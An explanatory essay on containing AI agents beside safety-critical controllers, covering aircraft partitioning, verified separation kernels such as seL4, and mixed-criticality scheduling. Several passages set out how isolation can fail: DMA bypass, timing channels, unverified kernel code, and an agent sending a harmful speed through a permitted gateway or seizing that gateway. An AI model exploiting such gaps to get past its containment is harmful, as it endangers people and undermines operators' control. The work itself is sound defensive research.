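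Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a disk transfer data to or from memory without involving the processor. On some computers, these transfers bypass the memory management unit, so a faulty maintenance program that cannot write to flight control's memory directly could use the disk to write there. Engineers can prevent this by physically limiting the addresses the device can reach or by connecting it to a separate memory. DMA can also cause delay, because even a transfer to the correct address competes with the running program for access to memory. A strict design must therefore prevent transfers from continuing into another partition's time window.

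Shared devices create further problems. The Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault sent garbage over an unchecked bus (a shared communication line), and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. Rushby recommends giving each shared device to a special partition that checks requests from the others. Without this partition, the kernel might also have to take a disk away from a program that runs out of time mid-operation, leaving the disk's data inconsistent. But the special partition itself becomes critical, since a flaw in it could let one program overwrite another's files.

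A bus can also fail if one computer transmits continuously and prevents the others from using it. According to Rushby, the only certain protection is a separate component that controls the computer's access to the bus and will not fail when the computer does. On a bus with a fixed timetable, this component needs its own clock and its own copy of the timetable.

Most of this analysis assumes that only one partition runs at a time. On multicore processors, several can run at once and slow each other down through shared memory. Lefebvre and colleagues describe this interference as a continuing research problem.

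### Limits of the aircraft approach

The approach depends on engineers fixing the configuration before flight. The schedule can change in the air, but only to one that engineers have already verified. ARINC 653 systems usually keep memory allocations fixed as well. Krodel and Romanski say these could in principle change during operation, but warn that this makes robust partitioning difficult to verify and advise manufacturers to discuss it early with the certification authority.

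Every partition also has a known supplier, who describes the program and its needs. An AI agent's supplier could not do this for the programs the agent writes, but the memory and time limits would still apply to those programs, because the hardware and kernel enforce the limits whatever the code does.

Partitioning does not protect functions from the failure of the computer they share. Krodel and Romanski consider two systems that can substitute for each other in an emergency, such as air traffic control communications and flight management. If both run on one IMA computer and it fails, the crew loses both. Engineers still need duplicate hardware, and they have to decide which functions can share a computer.

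The classic safety case mainly covers faults, some of which are harmless for safety but serious for security. When the kernel switches partitions, it may leave old values in some processor registers. Rushby considers this acceptable for safety if the next program never relies on those values. But a hostile program could read them and learn something about the previous partition. The later dispute over the Boeing 787's networks was also about deliberate attack. In its draft, the FAA calls the cybersecurity part of DO-297 inadequate and tells manufacturers to use separate cybersecurity standards instead.

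## Mathematical proof: separation kernels

A separation kernel lets partitions interact only through permitted channels, much as the kernel of a partitioned aircraft computer does. But the idea came from military security, so its designers expected hostile programs as well as faulty ones. Researchers have since proved mathematically that several such kernels isolate their partitions. The most thoroughly verified is seL4, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code.

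### One machine that behaves like several

In the 1970s, designers of secure computers tried to make the kernel enforce a single policy on every program. The usual policy, which stopped secret information from reaching less secret places, interfered with ordinary jobs. A program that queued documents for a printer had to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing. The policy forbade the deletions, so designers gave the program an exemption. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, objected that designers then had to verify the exempt programs too, and that nobody had worked out what to prove about them.

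Rushby proposed starting from a design with separate computers. In a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network, for example, one computer receives the readable messages, an encryption unit encrypts them, and a second computer sends them out. The network can deliver a message only if its header is readable, so headers bypass the encryption unit, and a small program called a censor checks that the bypass traffic looks legitimate. If there are no other wires, the receiving computer cannot leak a message by any other route, so nobody has to verify the large, complicated program it runs.

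A separation kernel recreates this arrangement on one computer. Each program should be unable to tell the shared computer from a machine of its own, joined to the others only by known wires. The kernel only isolates the programs and provides the connections between them. Programs such as the censor implement the rules about secrecy.

Rushby describes an early British example, the Secure User Environment, which ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory. Each partition had fixed memory and its own devices, and the designers banned direct memory access (DMA). There was no scheduler, so each partition ran until it gave up the processor. An endless loop in one partition would have stopped all the others. Rushby regarded this as a reliability problem but not a security problem, and later proofs about separation kernels have also dealt much more with information than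 with time.

Rushby suggested verifying such a kernel by "cutting the wires" between partitions. Two partitions that communicate must share some object, such as a memory location that one writes and the other reads. The verifier breaks this channel by giving each partition its own copy of the object, then proves that the partitions are completely isolated. If they are, the shared object must have been the only channel. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) reports that this method is subtly flawed for systems with channels, although the part that establishes complete isolation had survived close scrutiny.

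### Noninterference with three domains

Noninterference, which Di Vito considered too strict for aircraft, is a more general property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in the early 1980s. The computer starts in a fixed state and carries out a sequence of actions, *α*. Each action belongs to a domain, such as a partition, and returns an output to it. A policy lists which domains may influence which others. For any domain *u*, let *purge(α, u)* be the same sequence without the actions of domains that may not influence *u*. Let *run(α)* be the state that the computer reaches after *α*. The computer is secure if, for every sequence *α* and every action *a* that *u* performs next:

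*output(run(α), a) = output(run(purge(α, u)), a)*

In other words, whatever *u* checks, it gets the same answer as if the forbidden domains had done nothing.

This works well for partitions that should have no contact, but it fails when information is allowed to pass through an intermediary. Suppose an AI agent sends speed requests to a gateway program, which checks them and passes speeds on to a motor controller. The policy allows information to flow from the agent to the gateway and from the gateway to the controller, but not directly from the agent to the controller. Suppose also that the speed setting starts at 0 and the controller reads it after three actions.

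| Action | Ordinary purge for the controller | Intransitive purge for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests speed 5 | Removed | Kept |
| Gateway forwards the latest request | Kept | Kept |
| Agent requests speed 9 | Removed | Removed |
| Speed the controller then reads | 0 | 5 |

In the real run, the controller reads 5. The ordinary purge deletes both of the agent's requests, so the gateway has nothing to forward and the controller reads 0. Because these values differ, the system fails the definition even though it works as intended. Permitting a flow from the agent to the controller would remove the mismatch, but it would also let the agent write directly to the controller's memory.

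The policy here is intransitive, meaning that permission does not carry over from one step to the next. For such policies, Rushby adopts Haigh and Young's definition, which keeps an action if a later chain of permitted influences leads from it to the observer. This definition keeps the request for speed 5 because the gateway acted afterwards, and removes the request for speed 9 because the gateway did not act again. The controller now reads 5 in both the real run and the purged one, so the system passes. If a bug let the agent write directly to the controller's memory, the controller would read 9 in the real run and 5 in the purged one, and the system would fail.

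### Checking single steps

A computer can perform infinitely many sequences of actions, so nobody can check them all one by one. Unwinding conditions reduce the problem to checks on single actions. The verifier first decides which parts of the computer's state each domain can observe. Two states are equivalent for a domain if those parts are identical in both.

Rushby proved that a system is secure under the intransitive definition if it meets three conditions. Output consistency requires an action to return the same output in any two states that look alike to the domain performing it. Local respect requires an action to leave a domain's view unchanged if the policy forbids the acting domain from influencing that domain. Weak step consistency requires that if two states look alike to both the observer and the acting domain, they still look alike to the observer after the action.

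When the agent writes a request, local respect requires that nothing the controller can see changes. When the gateway forwards the request, the controller's view changes, and weak step consistency requires that change to depend only on what the controller and the gateway could already see. The older condition for transitive policies would allow it to depend only on what the controller could already see, which rules out forwarding. If every action meets the conditions, two runs that look alike after any number of actions still look alike after one more, and the result for whole sequences follows by induction.

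Rushby also derived a rule that engineers can apply to a table of memory permissions. If one domain can write to a location and another can read it, the policy must allow a flow from the writer to the reader. In the example, the agent must not be able to write to any location that the controller can read. The rule depends on the kernel enforcing the table correctly, and most of the work in a real proof is showing that it does.

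Other researchers have since argued that the intransitive definition is slightly too permissive. If two agents each have their own gateway to the same controller, the definition accepts a system that reveals to the controller which agent acted first, even though neither gateway could have had that information. The unwinding conditions are stricter and exclude this system, so a proof that uses them avoids the problem.

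### How seL4 controls access

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its developers moved everything they could out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. A research group in Sydney created it for general use, and an operator can configure it as a separation kernel.

Programs use seL4 through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, together with rights to use it. The kernel stores capabilities where programs cannot edit them, so a program can use the ones it holds but cannot forge new ones. An agent with no capability for the controller's memory cannot refer to it. The owner of a capability can give another program a copy with fewer rights and revoke the copy later.

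Capabilities also control the kernel's own use of memory. To create a new thread, a program has to supply the memory in which the kernel will record it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that one program therefore cannot make the kernel run out of memory for the others.

At start-up, an initial program holds capabilities for the whole system. It creates the partitions, gives each one its capabilities and then destroys itself. For the three domains, it could give the agent a page of memory that the gateway can read but not write, and the gateway a page that the controller can read but not write. The controller would have no channel for replies. seL4 also offers two-way messages. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues rule them out between partitions that need a one-way flow, because the sender can learn something from how the receiver responds. Within its partition, an agent could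 still use almost all the kernel's services, or even run a complete Linux system with its usual tools.

### The layers of proof

Researchers have built the guarantee for seL4 in layers. They checked the main proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

The team completed the functional correctness proof in 2009. It shows that the C code does only what a more abstract specification allows. For any starting state *s* and any sequence of events *e*, the states that the code can reach must be among those that the specification can reach:

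*reach(code, s, e) ⊆ reach(specification, s, e)*

Proving that the code follows its specification rules out whole classes of bugs, such as buffer overflows, because the specification contains no such behaviour. It also lets researchers prove further properties of the much simpler specification and then transfer them to the code. Murray and colleagues estimate that this reduced the work on information flow about tenfold. But correct code can still be insecure if the specification permits something harmful, so the team needed separate security proofs.

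The integrity proof followed in 2011. It shows that a running program can change only what its capabilities allow, even when the kernel acts on its behalf. A companion result shows that, in a suitable configuration, no partition can gain more authority than it had at the start. In that configuration, the agent can therefore never modify the controller's memory, however long it runs and whatever it requests from the kernel.

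In 2013, Murray and colleagues added the information-flow proof, which covers all 8,830 lines of C in the kernel at the time. They assume that every program in every partition is malicious, works with the others, and fully knows the kernel's code and configuration. These assumptions are at least as pessimistic as those behind most agent sandboxes.

The property they proved compares two possible starting states instead of deleting actions. It descends from nonleakage, which von Oheimb introduced in *Information Flow Control Revisited* to complement noninterference. Suppose that, for any partition *p* and number of steps *n*, two states agree about the scheduler, *p*, and every partition that may influence *p* during those steps, directly or through others. The contents of *p* must then be the same after *n* steps from either state. For example, if the agent runs and the gateway does not, the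 controller's memory ends up the same whatever the agent's memory contained.

Murray and colleagues chose this version because they gave seL4 a fixed timetable for partitions, similar to an aircraft computer's. Every partition may know the timetable, so the aim is to hide what a partition does while it runs, not how often it runs.

They proved the property with a single unwinding condition, where each step lasts from one timer tick to the next. After a step, the contents of *p* may depend only on the previous contents of *p*, the scheduler's data and, if the policy allows it, the partition that was running. If the policy forbids that partition from affecting *p*, the integrity proof already shows that *p* stays unchanged. Most of the effort went into permitted flows. When one partition signals another, for instance, the team had to consider every possible state of the receiver's end of the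 channel and show that the sender cannot detect any difference between them.

The work uncovered leaks that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own capability could find out whether another partition still held one. The team therefore required a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, kept where no partition can reach it. They also found that the kernel does not isolate one partition's device interrupts from another's, so the proof requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, and programs have to check their devices regularly instead. These restrictions suit a fixed design better than one in which an agent's permissions keep changing.

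A proof about C code holds for the running program only if the compiler correctly translates the code into the instructions that the processor runs. seL4's developers use GCC, a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. For some processors, a separate set of tools proves that the compiled program behaves as the C code should, so the compiler need not be part of the trusted computing base. Heiser (2021) announced this result for RISC-V, an open processor design, in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof.

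### Which processors the proofs cover

Each proof applies to a particular processor architecture and set of kernel options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and later announcements with Trustworthy Systems' summary in *The seL4 verification project*. All entries are for single-core configurations.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Proof to binary code |
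|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

The newest security result is the confidentiality proof for AArch64, finished by Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification. In March 2026, Heiser had expected it by the middle of the year. The seL4 Foundation announced the proof in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, published after 29 July 2026, judging by its place in the Foundation's *seL4 News*.

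This result is particularly relevant to agents because the verified AArch64 kernel can act as a hypervisor, so an agent could run in an ordinary Linux virtual machine. Hypervisor support also made the proof harder. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the data of virtual processors and floating-point units can remain in physical registers when the kernel switches programs, and Proofcraft needed new techniques to handle this. seL4 has no security proof for x86, which many servers use.

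The mixed-criticality version can also limit each task's processor time. It now has a correctness proof on RISC-V, and the equivalent proof for AArch64 is in progress. Engineers still need a separate timing analysis to choose the limits, as they do for the time windows on an aircraft computer.

No completed proof covers a kernel that runs on several cores. Heiser reports work on a multikernel, in which each core has its own copy of the kernel. At the September 2026 seL4 summit, speakers were still presenting prototypes and performance comparisons for multicore designs. The completed proofs therefore do not cover a server that handles mobile-network signals on some cores and AI applications on others, even if it runs seL4.

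### PROSPER and mCertiKOS

Many older proofs about separation kernels apply to a model of the kernel rather than its code. For INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time system, researchers checked a detailed model by computer but used a careful informal argument to link the model to the real code. Murray and colleagues point out that an error in the code could invalidate that proof without anyone noticing.

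Two other research kernels avoid this gap in different ways. Dam, Guanciale and colleagues verified the PROSPER kernel for ARMv7 in 2013. They compared the real system with an ideal one in which two partitions run on separate machines and exchange messages over an explicit channel, which is close to Rushby's original picture. PROSPER does far less than seL4, so the team could verify the kernel's machine instructions directly, including the parts written in assembly language.

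Costanzo, Shao and Gu published an information-flow proof for mCertiKOS, a small x86 kernel, in 2016. The proof covers both C and assembly code, whereas the seL4 proofs assume that the assembly code is correct. Their isolation result applies only when processes cannot send each other messages, so it would not cover an agent that must reach a controller through a gateway. Members of the same group also proved the functional correctness of a multicore successor, showing that verifying multicore kernels is feasible, but functional correctness alone does not establish that partitions are isolated.

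### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts of the system that the proofs assume are correct. These include about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the kernel's management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. This is little to trust compared with the host kernel beneath a container or microVM, but a mistake in any of these parts can break the isolation.

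Flaws that developers fixed in July 2026 illustrate this. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a missing check in cache maintenance could let a program with enough authority crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. The kernel also mishandled an Arm register when it switched between programs, so one program could overwrite a value that another relied on. Murray and colleagues had warned in 2013 that the proof could miss mishandled registers.

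The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. A later release, seL4 17.0.0, fixed more problems that the proofs did not cover, some of which Anthropic had reported. The proofs seem very reliable for the code they cover, so the remaining code is an obvious place to look for flaws.

DMA is a more serious restriction for AI. The proofs hold only if devices that access memory directly are absent or behave correctly, and the foundation says developers must formally verify their drivers. Graphics processors normally use DMA to fetch a model's data, and their drivers are large. Hardware can limit which addresses a device may reach, but none of the verified configurations accounts for this hardware. An agent that calls a model on another computer could avoid the graphics processor, but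 it would still need a network device, which usually uses DMA too.

Like aircraft partitioning, the theorems depend on correct configuration. For one 32-bit Arm configuration, developers can describe the intended access rights in a file and use a verified program to set them up at start-up. The program prevents errors in carrying out the description, but someone still has to check that the description is right. Murray and colleagues also assume that partitions cannot communicate through external devices. If the agent and the controller can both reach the same storage server, the proof does not cover data that passes between them through it.

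### Timing channels

The information-flow proof covers channels through stored data, such as memory, registers and the kernel's own records. Its model of time is too coarse to represent timing channels, such as those through a shared cache. Researchers have measured these timing channels on real hardware.

seL4's timetable had a weakness of its own in 2013. The kernel could not always interrupt a request that was in progress, so a partition that made one just before the end of its turn could delay the next partition. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing requests near the end of a turn, or allowing none at all, but each option costs performance or convenience.

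The Sydney group is developing time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms meant to prevent one partition from affecting another's timing. As of September 2026, it was still working on the proof and on one-way channels that leak nothing backwards through timing. Some of this depends on processor designers, because a kernel can clear hidden processor state only if the hardware provides a way to do it.

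### A harmful request through a permitted channel

Even if all the assumptions hold and there are no timing leaks, the agent can request speed 9,000, which would destroy the machine. The gateway would forward the request and the controller would carry it out.

This sequence does not violate intransitive noninterference. The definition keeps the agent's request in the purged run because the gateway acted after it, so the controller reads 9,000 in both the real run and the purged run. The unwinding conditions also hold, because the agent changed only its own page, which the gateway may read, and the gateway changed only its own page, which the controller may read. The integrity theorem allows both changes because each program had the right to change its own page.

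The proof treats the gateway as an arbitrary program, so it would hold whether the gateway rejected dangerous speeds or forwarded everything. It would hold even if the agent exploited a bug in the gateway and took control of it. The agent could then send the controller anything the gateway could send, but it still could not write to other parts of the controller's memory. This limits the damage, provided the controller can handle any message that arrives on that channel.

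Rushby recognised this limit in a 1992 report, where a footnote about the encryption device left what the encryption unit and the bypass must do as a separate problem. In the earlier paper, a censor checked traffic on the bypass, and Rushby expected a simple censor to reduce illicit communication to an acceptable level without eliminating it.

Developers can verify a gateway too. Heiser reports that most components in one seL4-based system have fewer than 500 lines of code, and that early experiments in verifying such components with automated tools look promising. A proof that the gateway never forwards a speed above 10 would stop the request for 9,000, but not a request for speed 5 while a technician has a hand in the machine. To prevent that, the specification would have to include the technician's safety, and the gateway would need a trustworthy way to detect that someone is there.

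## Scheduling analysis: guaranteeing processor time to critical tasks

Even if an agent cannot write to a controller's memory, the controller may finish its work too late. Engineers use scheduling analysis to rule this out. They start with an upper bound on how long each task can run and the operating system's rule for choosing between tasks. From these they calculate the latest time each task could finish. If every task meets its deadline even in the worst case, the set of tasks is schedulable.

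*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) adapted this analysis to tasks of unequal criticality. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2026) reviews the research that followed, covering publications up to the end of 2025. This is the review's fourteenth and last edition.

### Cautious bounds and idle processors

Engineers rarely know a task's true worst-case execution time, so they use a bound they believe is higher. For a minor function, they might take the longest time they saw in ordinary tests. For a more critical one, they might write tests to provoke slow runs. For the most critical, they might trace the paths through the code and count processor cycles. Vestal conjectured that the more confidence engineers need in a bound, the larger it becomes.

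Suppose a control task has never taken more than 4 ms, but the certifier won't accept a worst-case bound below 14 ms. With fixed time windows, as in a partitioned aircraft computer, the task needs a 14 ms window, and at least 10 ms of it goes unused in every normal run.

Vestal, who worked at Honeywell, compared bounds with measurements in three of the company's avionics systems. In the first, the longest measured times added up to 80.4% of the processor's capacity, while the times engineers had allocated for certification added up to 93%. The two totals were 56.8% and 80.4% in the second system, and 58.9% and 93.1% in the third. Engineers had therefore set aside about 13% to 34% of each processor's capacity for delays that nobody had observed. This is a smaller share than in the invented example, but the gap can be wider on more complex processors. Graydon and Bate report in *Safety Assurance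 Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* that analysis of a program's code can overestimate the true worst case by 100% or more when the processor has several levels of cache.

### Vestal's model

Each task in the model has a period *T*, a deadline *D*, a criticality level and an execution bound *C* for each level. A task is released when a new run becomes ready to start. *T* is the time between consecutive releases, and *D* is the time a run has to finish after its release. Vestal used Levels A to D from aircraft software, so one task could have four bounds, with the Level A bound at least as large as the others.

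The aim is to assure each task's deadline only to the level that the task needs. An engineer checks the deadline of a Level D maintenance task with Level D bounds for every task, including flight control, and checks the deadline of flight control with Level A bounds for every task that can delay it.

Vestal assumed fixed-priority scheduling, in which the operating system always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, interrupting any other. Engineers usually give higher priority to tasks with shorter deadlines. This is the best possible rule when each task has one execution-time bound and a deadline no longer than its period, but Vestal showed that it can fail when tasks have several bounds. In his example, a Level B task runs every 2 time units, with a Level B bound of 1 and a Level A bound of 2, and a Level A task needs 1 unit in every 4. If the Level B task has the higher priority,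 its Level A bound would let it use all the processor's time, so the Level A task has no guarantee of running. Both tasks meet their deadlines if the Level A task has the higher priority instead.

Vestal then estimated that the three Honeywell systems could take on 11%, 42% and 59% more work than traditional analysis would allow. The first gain required no change to how the system ran, while the other two came mostly from cutting long critical tasks into short slices that could run at high priority. These results are only suggestive, as Vestal acknowledged, because Honeywell had not collected separate bounds for each level and Vestal had to construct them from the measured and allocated times.

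### Adaptive mixed-criticality scheduling

*Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Davis, 2011) proposes a scheme that changes which tasks the computer runs when a bound proves too low. The scheme has two criticality levels. High-criticality tasks have a low bound, *C(LO)*, which the designer trusts, and a high bound, *C(HI)*, which satisfies the certifier. Low-criticality tasks need only the low bound.

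The computer starts in normal mode and runs all tasks by priority. The operating system measures how long each run has used the processor. If a run reaches its low bound without finishing, the computer switches to high-criticality mode and runs only high-criticality tasks. It can return to normal mode, for example, when no high-criticality task has work left.

If the designer is right about the low bounds, every task meets its deadline. If only the certifier's bounds hold, the high-criticality tasks still do. Engineers check this with three calculations. In normal mode, the worst-case response time of task *i*, from its release to the end of its run, is:

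*Rᵢ(LO) = Cᵢ(LO) + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ(LO) / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ(LO)*

The sum covers every task *j* with a higher priority than task *i*. The brackets round up, so *⌈Rᵢ(LO) / Tⱼ⌉* is the largest number of times that task *j* can start before task *i* finishes. Because the response time appears on both sides of the equation, the engineer starts with *Cᵢ(LO)* as the value of *Rᵢ(LO)*, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new *Rᵢ(LO)*, and repeats until the result stops changing or passes the deadline.

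The calculation for high-criticality mode is the same, except that it uses the high bounds and leaves out the low-criticality tasks. A system can pass both checks and still miss a deadline during the switch, when a critical task has already lost time to low-criticality work and now needs its full certified time. The response time through the mode change is at most:

*Rᵢ(change) = Cᵢ(HI) + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ(change) / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ(HI) + Σₖ ⌈Rᵢ(LO) / Tₖ⌉ · Cₖ(LO)*

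Here *j* stands for the high-criticality tasks with higher priority than *i*, and *k* for the low-criticality ones. The last term contains the normal response time because task *i* would already have finished if the switch happened any later, so low-criticality tasks can delay it only up to that point.

This formula gives a safe upper bound, which may be well above the real worst case. In one of Baruah and colleagues' examples, a task has a deadline of 100 time units and the formula gives a bound of 90. (The paper has 85, an arithmetic error that Burns and Davis (2022) correct in the previous edition of their review.) A more detailed method gives 59, and the slowest run that Baruah and colleagues construct takes 52.

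### An agent and a control task on one processor

Suppose a robot's processor runs two tasks, one of which belongs to an AI agent. The agent's task could be a short program it wrote to adjust a gripper. The numbers in this example are invented and leave out the time the operating system needs to switch between tasks.

| Task | Criticality | Priority | *T* and *D* | *C(LO)* | *C(HI)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
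| Agent's task | Low | Higher | 5 ms | 2 ms | None |
| Control task | High | Lower | 20 ms | 4 ms | 14 ms |

In normal mode, the agent's task finishes 2 ms after each release because nothing can interrupt it. The calculation for the control task starts at 4 ms. One run of the agent's task fits into that time, which raises the total to 6 ms. By then the agent's task has started again, so the total rises to 8 ms and stays there.

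During the mode change, the control task needs its certified 14 ms and may also have to wait 4 ms for the two runs of the agent's task that can start in the first 8 ms. The total is 18 ms, which is within the deadline.

In the worst case, the agent's task runs from 0 to 2 ms and the control task from 2 to 5 ms. The agent's task interrupts from 5 to 7 ms. The control task resumes at 7 ms, and by 8 ms it has used its 4 ms without finishing. The computer then switches modes and runs the control task without interruption from 8 to 18 ms, skipping the agent's runs due to start at 10 and 15 ms.

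Simpler arrangements fail. If the computer never stops the agent's task, the control task gets only 3 ms in every 5. After 20 ms it has had 12 of the 14 ms it needs, and it finishes at 24 ms. If the control task always goes first, the control task is safe, but the agent's task may wait 4 ms before it can start its 2 ms of work. It then finishes at 6 ms and misses its 5 ms deadline, even though neither task has exceeded its low bound.

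The agent's task uses 40% of the processor and the control task's certified bound is 70%, for a total of 110%. Vestal found it "vaguely troublesome" that a workload could be schedulable at more than 100% utilization. This is possible because the scheme never guarantees both amounts at once.

### Criticality, importance and priority

In the example, the agent's task is less critical but has the higher priority because it has less time to spare. Priority only determines which task runs first, while criticality determines which task keeps its guarantee when the low bounds fail. When Baruah and colleagues tested several schemes on thousands of randomly generated task sets, giving every high-criticality task a higher priority than every low-criticality one performed very badly.

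The word "criticality" also causes confusion within the research. Graydon and Bate found that papers used it for the level a safety standard assigns to a function, the harm a late task would cause, and engineers' confidence in an execution bound. A standard may assign a function a high level because a wrong answer would be dangerous, even if a late answer would do little harm. The importance of being on time can also change during operation. In Graydon and Bate's example, de-icing matters less to a drone in a dogfight than in normal flight, and vision and control matter more, but confidence in the tasks' execution bounds stays the same.

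Vardanega (2016) argued in a talk that criticality does not correspond directly to worst-case execution time. *Decoupling Criticality and Importance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (Bletsas, Awan and Souto, 2018) proposes treating criticality and importance as separate properties. Criticality would determine how much evidence a task needs before the system goes into use, and importance would determine which tasks to keep when there is too little time for all of them.

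### Abandoning low-criticality work

Some versions of the model permanently stop low-criticality tasks after a single overrun. Graydon and Bate write that it "strains credulity" to think any task could matter so little. Developers had also told them that some high-level functions depend on data from low-level ones. The developers justified this dependence by designing the high-level function to cope with missing data until the low-level one restarted. Never restarting the low-level function would undermine their safety argument.

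One reply is that the switch should never happen in a well-designed aircraft, though the analysis has to cover it because the certifier does not trust the low bounds. This reply is less convincing for a robot or a car, where developers may base their low bounds on ordinary testing. Baruah and Burns (2019), in *Incorporating Robustness and Resilience into Mixed-Criticality Scheduling Theory*, largely accept the criticism. They explain that the theory originally dealt only with checks made before the system runs, so many of its algorithms handle real overruns poorly.

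Researchers have since proposed gentler responses, such as running low-criticality tasks less often, giving them less processor time or dropping the least important first. In the example, the agent's task could keep 1 ms in every 5 after the mode change. The control task would then finish at exactly 20 ms, just meeting its deadline.

The designer could instead delay the switch by raising the control task's low bound from 4 to 9 ms. The control task's normal response time would rise to 15 ms and its response time through the mode change to 20 ms, so it would still meet its deadline. The agent's task would now lose its place only if the control task used more than 9 ms. But a switch would then leave no spare time for the agent's task, so the designer cannot have the full benefit of both options. Burns (2019) describes the same conflict with a different set of tasks. A design there can score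 4 for robustness (how much overrun it tolerates with everything still working), but it then scores 0 for resilience (how much service survives a larger overrun). If robustness falls to 1, resilience can reach ¾.

### The gap between the model and safety standards

Di Natale (2016), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, observes that industry and much of the research community seem to have different objectives. Esper, Nelissen and colleagues (2015), in *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?*, attribute part of the problem to the price of the standards. Many researchers could not afford them, so they relied on descriptions in earlier academic papers, and misreadings spread.

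Esper and colleagues explain that the automotive standard ISO 26262 sets a function's level from three factors: how severe the harm could be, how likely the dangerous situation is, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. Good control over the situation can often lower the level by two steps, so a function whose failure might kill someone could still have a low level because drivers can usually recover. A scheduler that dropped this function because of its low level could remove it just when the driver needed it.

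The standards also require independence between functions built to different assurance levels, which partitioning provides in aircraft. Under adaptive scheduling, an overrun in a high-criticality task stops all the low-criticality ones, so high-criticality tasks are independent of low-criticality ones but not the reverse. That may be acceptable for a gripper adjustment, but probably not for a Level C aircraft function that shares a processor with a Level A one.

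Graydon and Bate suggest using the method more narrowly, as evidence that less critical tasks cannot make more critical ones miss their deadlines. This seems to be its strongest use for AI agents too, since the operator mainly needs to protect the control task. The aviation industry is beginning to adopt adaptive schemes and considers the simple formula for the mode change good enough. A developer still has to convince a certifier that the execution bounds are sound, but Graydon and Bate found that none of the common standards clearly defines how much confidence is enough.

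### Enforced budgets and trusted estimates

In the equations, the agent's 2 ms and the control task's 14 ms are both execution bounds, but they need different evidence. The 14 ms is an estimate by engineers who have studied the control program and believe it never needs longer. The 2 ms can be a budget enforced by the operating system, which interrupts the agent's code after 2 ms whether or not it has finished.

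This distinction is essential for agent-written code, because there may be no credible estimate of its worst-case execution time. Guo and Baruah (2015), in *The concurrent consideration of uncertainty*, point out that finding the exact worst-case execution time of arbitrary code is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it for every program. Developers of control software make the analysis easier by restricting the code they write, for example by setting a known limit on the number of iterations of every loop. An agent could follow such rules, but an operator who relied on it to do so would have to check every new program before it ran.

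Vestal faced a similar problem with ordinary low-assurance software. Checking a Level A task required a Level A bound on every task that could interrupt it, including Level D tasks that nobody had shown to be free of endless loops. Vestal proposed having the computer enforce the bound. Baruah and colleagues made this enforcement an explicit part of their schemes, because verifying low-criticality tasks to the highest standard would be prohibitively expensive.

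Suppose the agent's code enters an endless loop as soon as it starts. Because the agent has the higher priority, without a budget it would keep the processor forever and the control task would never run. With a budget, the operating system stops the agent at 2 ms, leaving its work unfinished, and the control task finishes by 16 ms even if it needs its full 14 ms.

Under the 2011 rules, an overrun in any task triggers the mode change, so a looping agent would stop every other low-criticality task on the processor. A hostile agent could do this repeatedly. Baruah and colleagues also analyse a simpler scheme that cuts off only the task that has overrun. An integrator could apply this scheme to the agent and reserve the mode change for overruns in critical tasks. The control task would still finish within 18 ms because the agent could never use more than 2 ms per release.

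Burns and Davis emphasise that the operating system has to limit how often a task starts as well as how long it runs. If the agent's task could start every 3 ms instead of every 5 ms, the control task would be late even if each run of the agent's task stayed within 2 ms. The control task's normal response time would rise to 12 ms, and its response time through the mode change to 22 ms.

Processor-time budgets are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, so Baruah and colleagues require that software to meet the same assurance level as the most critical task, as in aircraft partitioning. The correctness proof for seL4's mixed-criticality version is useful evidence of that reliability, whereas containers rely on the whole Linux kernel to limit processor time.

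The equations also assume that tasks are independent. If the agent's low-criticality task has locked a shared log file when the operating system stops it, the control task could wait indefinitely for the lock. Researchers have developed protocols for this, such as letting the agent's task finish with the file first, but engineers then have to add the delay to the calculation.

Much of what agents do can be scheduled more simply. An agent that summarises maintenance records has no 5 ms deadline, so the control task can always have priority. The agent then gets at least 6 ms in every 20 ms, and usually 16 ms or more. The agent needs no budget to protect the control task's processor time, because the operating system interrupts the agent whenever the control task is ready. Adaptive scheduling is worthwhile only when the agent's work has tight deadlines of its own.

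Neither priority nor a budget can protect the control task from a wrong estimate of its own execution time. In the adaptive example, the task would still meet its deadline if it needed 16 ms, but not if it needed 17 ms. Cutting it off at 14 ms would not help, because the motors would not receive a new command.

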